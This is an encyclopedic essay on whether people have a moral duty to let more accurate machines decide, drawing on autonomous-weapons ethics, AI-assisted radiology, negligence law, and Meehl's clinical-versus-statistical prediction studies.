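# Is There a Moral Duty to Let the More Accurate Machine Decide?

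## What it means to ask who should decide

Whether there is a moral duty to let a more accurate machine decide is disputed in applied ethics and law. Defenders of the duty hold that where a machine makes fewer grave mistakes than people do at some task, keeping the decision in human hands is itself wrong, because it leads to deaths or ill health that the machine would have prevented. The dispute is mainly in military ethics, where it concerns autonomous weapons, and in medical law, where it concerns programs that read scans and suggest diagnoses. Political philosophy bears on both, because philosophers have long argued over whether knowing better gives anyone a right to rule.

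Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy command post in a town. An operator watching a video feed can pick out the target and release the weapon, or the commander can launch an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. (The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) uses a similar definition from the US Department of Defense in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*.) Suppose also that in such strikes the autonomous weapon has killed fewer civilians on average than operators have.

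Suppose a radiologist looks at a breast scan and judges a small shadow harmless, but a program has marked the same shadow as suspicious. Over several years, the program has missed fewer cancers than the hospital's radiologists.

Neither case is far from existing practice. Horowitz considers the Israeli Harpy, a missile that loiters until it detects a certain type of radar, arguably autonomous already. Many militaries also have close-in defence guns with an automatic mode for when missiles arrive too fast for an operator to aim at each one. In medicine, Amelie Berz's *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) describes learning systems that help British hospitals read prostate scans and assess strokes.

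The decider is whoever or whatever settles what happens in such a case. It may be a person, a machine, or both together under a fixed rule. For instance, the rule might be that a program reads every scan and a radiologist rereads those on which the program's confidence is low.

### Permission, adoption and following

People who argue about these cases often treat three questions as one: whether the hospital may use the program, whether it must, and whether, once the program is in use, a radiologist who disagrees with its output must act on it anyway. Berz, who writes about English negligence law, separates them, asking when clinicians "may, must, or must not" use such systems or rely on them.

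Nobody can have a duty to do what is forbidden, so the first question is whether letting the machine decide is permitted. Berz points out that the law cannot oblige a doctor to use a device if using it would already be negligent, as it may well be when no regulator has approved the device. But showing that something is permitted does not show that it is a duty. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend the use of autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, the weapons put civilians on the other side at less risk than an all-human army would. If they are right, a commander may launch an autonomous weapon that meets these conditions, but it would take a further argument to show that a commander who orders a human-directed strike instead has wronged anybody.

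A duty to adopt is a duty to bring a machine into use for a whole class of decisions. It falls mostly on the people who set policy, such as a defence ministry or a hospital board. Accuracy is one possible reason for such a duty, but there are others that are easily mistaken for it. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Erich Riesen argues that states ought to deploy autonomous weapons once they follow the laws of war as well as human-directed systems do. They need not do better, because the argument rests on sparing a state's own soldiers death, trauma and guilt. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* also describes a moral imperative, based on protecting American troops and improving the chance of military success. Neither argument is that a commander should prefer the autonomous weapon because it kills fewer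 civilians.

Greater accuracy does not always settle whether a program should be adopted. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), a modelling paper on deployment decisions, simulates a case of cancer screening in which clinicians accept every recommendation of a program slightly more accurate than they are. Patients are better off overall, but with the settings chosen, the result still weighs against deployment.

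A duty to follow is the narrower duty to act on the machine's output in a particular case instead of overriding it with a human decision. A hospital could have a duty to buy the program even if its radiologists had no duty to follow it. They might use it as a second reader, whose marks they must look at but may reject. The obvious reply is that rejecting the marks loses the accuracy that justified the purchase. Philosophers call this the track-record argument, and Benjamin Lange (2025) sets it out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* before resisting it. According to the argument, if a source is reliably right more often than you are, you do best to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two risks moving the result closer to your own error rate.

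Lange would have the user treat the output as one weighty reason among others. The user defers by default, and holds back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error;
- a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account.

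The last of these is the interesting one for the radiologist. If the patient once had surgery at that spot and the program works from the image alone, the radiologist knows a possible explanation for the shadow that the program's output is not based on. If the radiologist only thinks the shadow looks harmless, the case for overriding the program is much weaker, because its output is already based on the same image.

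With weapons, adopting a machine can be almost the same as following it. A fully autonomous weapon, as Riesen describes it, can work without a communications link to its operator. After launch there may be nobody who can override it, so the commander who chooses the weapon has in effect accepted its choices in advance. The ship's gun in automatic mode is different because a person can stop it with a switch.

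### What "more accurate" leaves open

Accuracy is how rarely a decider errs on a stated task. It only makes sense to count each kind of error separately, because a decider can avoid one kind entirely and still be useless. For example, a weapon that never fires kills no civilians, and a program that marks every scan as suspicious misses no cancers.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the hospital screens 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer. The radiologist misses 3 of the cancers and calls back 40 healthy women for further tests. The program misses 1 cancer and calls back 90 healthy women. Now suppose a second clinic sees 1,000 women who have already found a lump, of whom 100 have cancer. The radiologist and the program each keep their error rates there.

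| Patients | Decider | Cancers missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, 10 cancers in 1,000 | Radiologist | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Screening, 10 cancers in 1,000 | Program | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| Lump clinic, 100 cancers in 1,000 | Radiologist | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Lump clinic, 100 cancers in 1,000 | Program | 10 | 82 | 92 |

In screening, the radiologist reads 95.7 per cent of scans correctly and the program 90.9 per cent, so by that measure the radiologist is more accurate. But the program finds 9 of the 10 cancers and the radiologist only 7. Switching to the program spares 2 women a missed cancer and gives 50 others a needless recall, which is an improvement only if a missed cancer is more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say it is, but that is a judgement about harm, which testing the software can't settle. In the lump clinic, where only the patients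 are different, the program finds 20 more cancers than the radiologist and raises about 46 more false alarms, so the ratio at which it becomes the better choice drops from 25 to a little over 2.

Whether a machine is more accurate also depends on which human it is compared with. A program that outperforms the average doctor, as Berz observes, may not outperform a particular doctor. The commander has a similar difficulty with places, because an average taken over many battlefields may be a poor guide to one town. According to *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, some systems are less reliable on average but more reliable in particular environments, just as a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. And since a person chooses and launches either weapon, the commander is comparing two arrangements of people and equipment rather than a person with a machine.

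Finally, a machine can succeed at a narrow task and still fail at the one people care about. The Harpy might be nearly faultless at finding radars, but Horowitz notes that it would destroy a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base, because it doesn't distinguish between them. That is left to whoever launches it. Some of what people care about may not count as error at all. Horowitz reports the worry that a human soldier might spare an enemy who looks about to give up, while a robot would carry out its order. If the enemy was still a lawful target, a count of unlawful killings would not show the difference.

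### Authority, and the difference between wrong and blameworthy

Even if all of that is settled and the machine is better on every count that matters, someone may still say that the decision belongs to a person. This is a claim of human authority, meaning that a person has the right to make or reverse a decision whether or not that person is the more accurate decider. Because the claim is not about accuracy, evidence that the machine errs less often does not refute it.

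The philosopher David Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) gives the best-known statement of the idea that knowing more does not by itself give someone a right to command. We defer to doctors because they know more than we do, but their right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to a right to command the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund challenges anyone who thinks economists should have more votes because they know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives others a reason to believe something, while a practical authority issues directives that give others a reason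 to act. The program's record makes it a candidate for theoretical authority over what the shadow is, but doesn't settle whether anyone must act as it recommends.

Accuracy still matters. Estlund's model is the jury trial. A properly conducted trial binds the jailer even when the verdict is mistaken, and a jailer who frees a prisoner because he personally believes the prisoner is innocent acts wrongly. But a court that reached its verdicts at random would have no such authority. A procedure must be reasonably good at finding the truth to have authority, and it can keep that authority even if a more accurate procedure exists.

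The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose view *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts with Estlund's, holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need to assess the authority's track record but need not understand its reasoning, so a machine with a long enough record might qualify. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) takes the opposite side for automated decision systems in particular. It argues that expertise, efficiency and accuracy cannot make power over citizens legitimate, because none of them ensures that the power is consistent with citizens' freedom or equality. Its concern is who should hold power and under what constraints. This seems to leave room for a legislature to hand some class of decisions to a machine, so humans could keep authority without deciding every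 case themselves.

Most of this work is about states and their laws, and it does not apply straightforwardly to the two cases. If a doctor's right to act comes from the patient's consent, then the patient has the strongest claim to decide about the shadow on the scan, and the radiologist needs some other justification for overriding the program. The civilians in the town have consented to neither the operator nor the autonomous weapon.

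A human decision can also be wrong without anyone deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, so that she falls and breaks an arm. The act is wrong because it harms Mary for no good reason. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he ignored a sign above the button. In the same way, a commander might wrongly choose the deadlier of two weapons but not deserve blame, because he had no way to learn the other's record.

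### Three positions

One view is that greater accuracy alone creates the duty, so whoever keeps a less accurate human in charge does wrong. Simpson and Müller report that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who is readily associated with this view, holds only that fewer deaths would make deployment justified, which makes it permissible rather than required. A second view, which Berz defends for medicine, is that a duty to adopt or follow a system arises only after trusted institutions have endorsed it and its users can understand enough about it to judge when to rely on it. A third view is that some decisions must stay with a human however well the machine performs. Its leading proponent is the philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Horowitz quotes as writing that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes".

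Asaro's objection concerns killing and the administration of justice, so someone persuaded by it could still think, without contradiction, that the radiologist ought to defer to the program.

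## The general argument that the less accurate human decision is wrong

Someone can accept the case for the more accurate machine in a hospital and reject it on a battlefield because the case rests on several premises, and they need not all hold in both places. In general form, the argument is:

1. People whose decisions may wrongfully harm others must decide in the way that causes the least wrongful harm, where doing so costs little.
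2. For a certain class of decisions, letting the machine decide would cause less wrongful harm than letting a person decide, and would cost little.
3. No other consideration outweighs this difference.
4. So insisting on a human decision in that class is wrong.

Wrongful harm here includes the death of a civilian in a strike and the death of a patient whose cancer a radiologist missed, even if no one is to blame. The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject a premise or show that one needs a further condition.

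### Which premise each opponent denies

The first premise is more demanding than it sounds, as ordinary driving shows. In a paper attached to a Monash University (2018) submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard observe that people have a much weaker right to endanger others without their consent than to endanger themselves. Yet the law, they note, tolerates a good deal of danger that a lower speed limit would reduce. Anyone who thinks the law is right about this must either say that driving more slowly is too great a burden or give up the premise. Some defenders of autonomous weapons don't rely on the premise. Arkin, Simpson and Müller argue only that fewer deaths would make the weapons permissible, which requires no duty to minimise harm.

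Other opponents doubt that the machine would cause less harm. In medicine, more evidence may not be enough to resolve this doubt. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather give no treatment and watch closely. Clinical guidelines do not settle the matter, and the patient is afraid of the drug after a bad experience with it. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. A hospital could still compare how patients fare under the program and under its doctors, but it would first have to decide how many bleeds are as bad as one fatal clot.

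Berz holds that a legal duty to follow a program arises, if at all, only when the program has lawful approval, an institution has endorsed it, it applies to the patient at hand and the clinician can interpret its output. These conditions do not fit neatly under any one premise. Approval and applicability bear on whether the program would do less harm to this patient. Interpretability is an extra condition, so Berz can accept that a program errs less often and still leave the clinician free to disagree with it.

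Asaro denies the third premise for decisions to kill. He thinks the difference in accuracy does not outweigh what is wrong with delegating them. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a paper on the morality of medicine, argues similarly that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a system with no capacity for moral choice. That may be true, but a radiologist who follows a program can remain accountable for following it, so the objection needs a further step to show that deferring is wrong. Bjerring and Busch, whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, offer a more direct challenge. They accept that a doctor who wants to be right should adopt a superior system's verdict, but they think doing so violates central principles of patient-centred medicine.

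### The oldest version, from psychology

Psychologists were having this argument decades before programs could read scans. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave it its classic form in a 1954 book that compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, somebody weighs the facts in their head or discusses them at a case conference. In statistical prediction, an equation, table or computer program combines the facts and always gives the same answer for the same facts.

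Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the earliest comparison they know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

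Later studies gave the human judges more help. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their high school record. The counsellors had both, along with personality tests, background forms and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. In 1941 Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Among patients who went into remission, the scale predicted 90 per cent correctly and the psychiatrists 52 per cent. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Many of the items on the scale were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, so the advantage came from how the scale combined them.

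By 1996 Grove had collected 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. A study counted as a win for one side only if the difference in accuracy was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. By this standard the statistical method won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were roughly equal. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more, and the formula never used more information than the clinicians had. The 8 studies that the clinicians won had nothing obvious in common.

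People are less accurate partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Goldberg fitted an equation to each of 29 clinicians' judgements about which patients were psychotic and which neurotic, to imitate how that clinician weighed the results of a personality test. Each equation used its clinician's imperfect weights but applied them the same way every time, and each predicted the actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated.

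Grove and Meehl concluded from results like these that when people's freedom, careers or safety are at stake, using the less efficient way of predicting is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". The psychologist Robyn Dawes went further in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules* (online 2022). Dawes says that professionals should use a well-validated rule where it predicts better than they do, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction", and that in psychology, at least, it is unjustified to use the rule merely to inform their own judgement. Even Robert Holt, who had criticised Meehl's position for 40 years, conceded that clinicians who think they can predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer are foolish and at times unethical.

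The evidence supports this conclusion less uniformly than the score of 64 to 8 suggests. Another 64 studies found roughly equal results, and in those cases switching to the formula would have reduced errors little or not at all. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties for the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But saving money is a different reason from sparing people harm. The studies also measured predictions, but a decision depends on how bad each kind of error is too. Whether Burgess's count was more useful to a parole board than the psychiatrists' predictions depends partly on how the board weighs keeping a harmless person in prison against releasing someone who will offend again.

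Grove and Meehl also defend the third premise against people who think something matters more than accuracy. One objection is that a formula treats the patient as an object. They reply that caring about someone means wanting what is good for them, so a practitioner who chooses a worse method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the practitioner's own emotional ends. Besides, a doctor can choose a drug on statistical grounds and still talk to the patient kindly. This is a good answer to someone who thinks formulas are cold, but not to Asaro, whose objection to delegating a killing doesn't depend on how the person delegating it feels.

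Grove and Meehl reject another objection, that statistics describe groups and don't apply to a unique person. They ask the reader to imagine having to play Russian roulette once, choosing between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. The odds matter to that choice even though there will be only one shot.

Meehl also made a more modest demand in *Credentialed Persons, Credentialed Knowledge*, where he argued that it is unethical for psychologists who deal with people's health or freedom to pretend that clinical experience is enough and that quantitative research on their methods is unnecessary. This is a duty to find out which method is better, and it applies even before anyone knows the answer. Modern versions of the argument tend to refer to what the clinician knows. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an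 interview study about AI tools for detecting melanoma, suggests that it would be unethical for clinicians to prefer information they know comes from a less accurate source. Without a duty to find out, a hospital could avoid this obligation by never testing its own doctors.

### What follows for adoption and for overrides

Dawes demands that professionals stay out of the prediction altogether, which combines a duty to adopt the machine with a duty to follow it. Accuracy supports these two duties to different degrees, as an example shows.

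Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows cancer. The person gets 100 wrong and the machine gets 60 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. So only the person is wrong on 80 questions, and only the machine is wrong on 40. Because each question has just two possible answers, these 120 questions are the only ones on which they disagree, and the machine is right on 80 of them.

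| Rule for the 120 disagreements | Errors both make | Errors in disagreements | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the person | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Override the machine in a random half | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Always follow the machine | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Override the machine only when it is wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If a hospital is choosing between the person alone and the machine alone, choosing the machine prevents 40 errors, and the hospital doesn't need to know which cases they are. In this sense, better average accuracy supports adopting the machine. Even a hospital whose doctors override the machine at random does better than one without it.

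Suppose instead that the person overrides the machine in *k* of the disagreements and is right in a share *q* of those cases. Each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so the total is 60 − *kq* + *k*(1 − *q*), or 60 + *k*(1 − 2*q*). This is lower than 60 only if *q* is more than one half. Random overrides are right only a third of the time, because the person is right in 40 of the 120 disagreements.

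Grove and Meehl use the same arithmetic against a famous objection. If a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stick to the formula. Clinicians like to think that they often have this kind of information. But if they were right more often than not when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they generally are not.

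Grove and Meehl acknowledge that this does not show that every kind of override is a mistake. The many disagreements that arise only because the clinician has weighed the same facts less consistently can hide a smaller group in which the clinician knows something extra. In the example, suppose a radiologist overrides the program only for patients with a surgical scar at the suspicious spot. If there are 15 such overrides and 12 are right, the total number of errors falls from 60 to 51, even though the radiologist is right in only a third of all 120 disagreements. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians should set a high threshold for overriding, but they knew of no study testing whether this works. Later experiments have measured how well people and machines perform together, but the arithmetic is enough to show that Dawes's rule of never overriding is not always the most accurate one.

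The rule of one half also assumes that every error is equally bad. If a missed cancer is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist is justified in recalling a woman whom the program has cleared when the chance that she has cancer is above 1 in 26. The radiologist is justified in dismissing a scan that the program has marked as suspicious only when the chance that the woman doesn't have cancer is above 25 in 26.

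Pozzi and colleagues report that Kempt and Nagel recommend asking for a second human opinion whenever the doctor and the program disagree. If the hospital overrides the program only when the second doctor agrees with the first, the same test applies to those cases, and the rule fails if the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

Good overrides also depend on people keeping the skill and attention to make them. Lange worries that specialists who always defer will lose the ability to notice when a system fails. Sparrow and Howard argue that a person supervising a car that drives itself reliably 99.9 per cent of the time will soon stop watching the road, and may need from 2 to more than 30 seconds to understand what is happening when they have to take over. A right to override may therefore be much less useful on the road than in a radiology department, where the doctor has time to look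 at the scan again.

### Free not to act, but not free to act in the worse way

The argument so far assumes that someone will make the decision. But a commander may be free to call off a strike, and a doctor may be free not to volunteer at a clinic abroad. It would be strange if the existence of a better machine obliged either of them to act.

The philosophers Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, state the duty in a way that avoids this. They argue that a person pursuing any end must not use a means that puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury than another means that is equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly. They say that if driverless cars were as available and effective as ordinary ones, cost about the same and endangered others less, driving yourself would be wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is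 wrong now. Nobody would have to make the journey, but anyone who did would have to travel the safer way. Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10 per cent higher risk, imposed on a large population, as significant.

The duty is therefore conditional. One may do nothing or act on the machine's decision, but one may not act on the more harmful human decision when the machine's is available without extra burden.

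Conditional duties of this kind lead to a puzzle that Joe Horton called the "all or nothing problem" in 2017. Two children are in mortal danger, and you can save one or both of them, but either way you will lose your arms. It seems permissible to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. It also seems wrong to save only one, since saving both would require no greater sacrifice. It seems to follow that someone who is not going to save both ought to save neither, which is hard to believe.

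Horton's solution is that anyone willing to lose their arms to save one child acquires a duty to save both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds it odd for morality to ask more of the generous than of the selfish. He instead rejects the inference that, because saving neither child is permissible and saving only one is wrong, someone who won't save both ought to save neither. Suppose you could save a hundred children by dying in a pit of hot coals, or, by pressing a different button, save the same hundred and also another child's foot. Not saving the foot would be gratuitous, but it would be absurd to tell someone who won't save it that they ought to let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that you ought to save both children or neither, but that if you are not going to save both, you may save one or none.

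The volunteer doctor is in a similar position. The doctor may stay at home, but it would be wrong to go and then refuse to use a program that finds more cancers at no extra cost. If the doctor is going to refuse the program anyway, the patients are still better off with the doctor than without, so going remains conditionally permissible. The duty to use the better machine is therefore not a reason to close a clinic that lacks one.

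The commander's position is different, because a strike with the deadlier weapon may kill civilians who would be safe if there were no strike. In Pummer's everyday example, someone who refuses to make a kind remark should keep quiet rather than make a nasty one. Likewise, if the more precise weapon is available and only a strike with that weapon would be justified, a commander who refuses to use it ought to call off the strike. If the whole war is unjust, the commander ought not to strike with either weapon, but a commander who will strike anyway ought still to use the less deadly one.

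Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the puzzle. Wang (2024), in *Conditional Obligation, Permissibility, and the All or Nothing Problem*, finds none of the proposed solutions fully satisfactory. Horton and Pummer both think it wrong to save only one child, so their disagreement over what follows matters little here. Pummer acknowledges that some philosophers, including Thomas Sinclair, dispute the more general principle that it is wrong to do much less good when doing more would require no greater sacrifice. The machine is also a harder case than Horton's two children. Anyone who saves both children also saves the one, but switching to the machine in the 1,000 cases corrects 80 errors and introduces 40 new ones, so some people do worse. Pummer thinks it would still be wrong to save one child instead of five others when the sacrifice is the same, though this is less obvious than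 in Horton's case.

### Whether withholding the machine does harm or allows it

Many philosophers hold that killing someone is harder to justify than letting someone die. If they are right, how much people must give up to avoid a harm depends on whether they would be doing it or allowing it, which matters for the first premise. For example, you may refuse to give up your arms to save two children, but you may not kill two children to keep your arms. Bhargava and Berkey quote the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, who holds that it is reasonable to make people put up with great inconvenience to avoid killing others.

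A commander who orders the less precise strike does harm, even if his choice is described as "withholding" the autonomous weapon, because the strike he ordered kills the civilians. He may therefore have to accept delay or extra expense to use the autonomous weapon, if it really is better. Defence is different because the enemy does the harm. If a ship's captain keeps an automatic gun in manual mode and a missile gets through and kills the crew, the captain has failed to prevent their deaths. But the captain has a special responsibility for the crew, and so cannot excuse the failure as a bystander might.

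Doctors do some harms and allow others. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the disease kills the patient and the radiologist allows it. If a false alarm leads to needless surgery, the surgeon does the harm. In the case that Pozzi and colleagues describe, too much blood thinner might cause a fatal bleed, while too little might let a clot kill the patient. Grove and Meehl point out that, in decision theory, doing nothing is also a form of action. This is a good reason to estimate the results of waiting as carefully as those of treatment, but it does not show that waiting and treating are morally alike. The distinction between doing and allowing harm is less important in medicine because the doctor has taken on the patient's care. A doctor who could easily prevent a death and does not can hardly use the disease as an excuse.

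A legislator who bans the machine may do more than allow harm, even though she neither orders a strike nor treats a patient. Someone who fails to throw a rope to a drowning swimmer lets the swimmer drown, but someone who grabs the arm of a person about to throw one seems to do something closer to killing. Banning a program that hospitals already want to use is like grabbing the arm, while declining to pay for the program is more like not throwing the rope. When a legislature forbids its own army to use the more precise weapon, the state itself kills the additional people who die.

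Banning a machine may still be right if the machine is worse than people or nobody knows how good it is. Sparrow and Howard think it would be unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that it should be illegal for humans to drive once the cars endanger other people less than human drivers do. Bhargava and Berkey likewise argue that the state could then ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars, for much the same reasons that support compulsory vaccination. A legislature that declined to pass such a ban would be allowing the harm that drivers do. Banning the safer cars would be harder to justify, because it would stop people from avoiding that harm.

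## The case for a duty to use more precise autonomous weapons

The best-known argument for a duty to use unmanned weapons is based on pilots' safety rather than accuracy. In "Moral Predators" (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces must use drones, which pilots fly from the ground, wherever they can. Erich Riesen later extended the argument to autonomous weapons. Ronald Arkin argues for autonomous weapons on separate grounds, starting from the deaths of civilians. Some international lawyers think the law of war already requires commanders to choose the weapon that harms civilians least.

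### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser starts from a principle about what a person who gives an order owes to the person who carries it out, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. If X orders Y to achieve a good goal, then, other things being equal, X must choose a means that doesn't violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. X must also not expose Y to a risk of death, unless taking that risk helps to achieve the goal "in some way that cannot be gained via less risky means".

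Suppose an air force could destroy a rocket launcher equally well by sending a drone or by sending a pilot over the enemy's air defences. Risking the pilot's life would achieve nothing, so the air force would wrong the pilot by ordering the flight. Strawser concludes that a military is ethically obliged to use drones for any just action if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability" (quoted in Riesen's post on the Blog of the APA).

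Both conditions limit the duty. The principle covers only orders to pursue good goals, so it does not support an army with an unjust aim. And if a low-flying pilot could tell the launcher from a parked lorry but the drone's camera could not, the risk to the pilot would serve a purpose, and the air force could send the pilot.

Civilians matter to Strawser's argument only as a constraint. If two drones have crews at the same base in Nevada, and one drone carries a missile that kills fewer bystanders, the rule against unnecessary risk doesn't favour either drone, because neither crew is in danger. The commander may still have to choose the more precise one, since the principle also forbids means that violate the demands of justice. But then justice demands precision for some other reason, and Strawser's principle assumes that reason without giving it. Hall reads Strawser the same way in *Just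 War Contra Drone Warfare*, an essay against drones. He says Strawser mentions precise killing briefly, but that Strawser's emphasis is "squarely on the lower risk to U.S. combatants".

According to *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), a post on the blog The Other Side of History, Strawser cites statistics in which drones killed far fewer noncombatants per combatant than conventional forces did. He also notes that crews can correct the course of one type of missile after launch. He offers this evidence of precision to answer the objection that drone crews are bad at telling civilians from fighters. If this answer succeeds, it removes an objection to the duty, but the duty still rests on the pilot's safety.

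Measures that protect soldiers may endanger civilians. NATO lost nobody in the 1999 Kosovo war, while about 500 civilians died. Olsthoorn quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook as saying that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. Michael Walzer, who wrote the classic *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), holds that soldiers must accept some danger to themselves to spare civilians.

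A drone may remove the conflict. With nobody on board, it can fly lower and slower than a manned aircraft, which gives its remote crew a better view of the people below. Olsthoorn argues that refusing to use it because its crew is safe might mean endangering both pilots and civilians just to prove the pilots' valour. That seems right when a drone replaces a manned aircraft on the same mission. But states also use drones where they would not send a pilot, as in targeted killings in Pakistan or Yemen. A strike that would not otherwise have happened can only add to civilian deaths that day.

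Hall reports a related complaint by Grégoire Chamayou, the author of *A Theory of the Drone*. Defenders of drones compare them with bombers because both fly. Chamayou thinks the better comparison is with other ways of killing a particular person. A Hellfire missile from a Predator drone kills people within about 15 metres, and a grenade kills them within about 3. By this measure the grenade is more precise, but a soldier has to get close enough to throw it. Strawser's concern for the soldier favours the missile, while a concern for bystanders may favour the grenade. (The blast radius isn't everything, of course. Soldiers who come under fire may end up using a good deal more than one grenade.)

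Strawser himself does not extend his principle to autonomous weapons. He recommends that Western states ban them but keep using drones. The principle holds only when other things are equal, so strong enough reasons can override it, and he thinks the in-principle objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough. Extending the principle would also save almost no pilots' lives, because a drone pilot in Nevada is already in hardly any danger of being killed by the enemy.

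### Riesen's extension to guilt and psychological harm

Riesen replies that soldiers need protection from more than death. Under his extended principle, a state should avoid exposing its own soldiers to unnecessary "moral, psychological, and lethal risk". Psychological risk includes depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. Distance does not remove this risk. Olsthoorn cites Peter Lee, a former air force chaplain who studied British Reaper drone crews and found that they may be less detached than the crew of a jet passing low over the enemy. If autonomous weapons meant that fewer people had to decide to kill, fewer would suffer this psychological harm.

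Riesen thinks autonomous weapons would lower a soldier's moral risk, by which he means the risk of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful killing. (Moral philosophers more often use "moral risk" for the chance that an act is wrong because of a moral consideration one is unsure about.) The weapons would do this by spreading blame among more people and shifting it to those higher up. If such a weapon wrongly kills a civilian in the conditions it was built for, much of the blame falls on the people who designed, tested or approved it. It may even fall on an international body that set the tolerance level (how reliable the weapon had to be) and allowed too many civilian deaths.

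To argue that spreading blame is good, Riesen imagines that the United States, in a just war, can bomb a house containing three terrorist leaders and three civilians. The strike would not endanger American troops. The leaders are not known to be an active threat, but nobody will be able to track them after they leave. The decision could be made by a senior commander alone or by a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders, who would hear the case and take a secret majority vote. Riesen assumes that the commander and the panel are equally likely to decide correctly. He still prefers the panel, because no one person would carry all the blame if the strike turned out to be wrong.

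Here he relies on an analogy with pain. It is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100 units, because the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. Suppose blame is similar, and its badness for the person who bears it grows with the square of the amount. Then the badness is 121 if one commander bears 11 units of blame, but only 11 in total if 11 panel members bear one unit each.

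But blame may not divide like this. When several people commit a murder together, we don't usually think that each is guilty of a fraction of it. A majority of the panel is at least six people, so if everyone who votes for a wrongful strike is fully to blame for the three civilian deaths, at least six people are fully to blame instead of just the commander. Riesen needs to show that each person is less to blame when blame is shared. The analogy with pain assumes this, because it starts from units that are already divided.

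Riesen stipulates that the two deciders are equally accurate, so even if he is right, the example shows only that soldiers' guilt can break a tie. It doesn't show how much accuracy a state may give up to spare its soldiers guilt. It is also unclear whether accuracy would stay the same once responsibility is shared. Riesen concedes that sharing responsibility might make a drone pilot less careful and so lead to more unjust killings, but he says that it can't change how an autonomous weapon behaves. It might, however, change how carefully people design and test the weapon, since they would now share the responsibility.

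Riesen's other argument is that robots could spare the people they are used against. According to just war theory, as Riesen presents it, soldiers must use non-lethal force when they can achieve their aim that way without unnecessary danger to themselves. Human soldiers seldom can, because someone who tries to disarm an enemy is likely to get shot. A robot can take that risk, since losing a robot costs only money. Riesen cites John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them, so that a civilian who keeps a gun for protection would lose only the gun.

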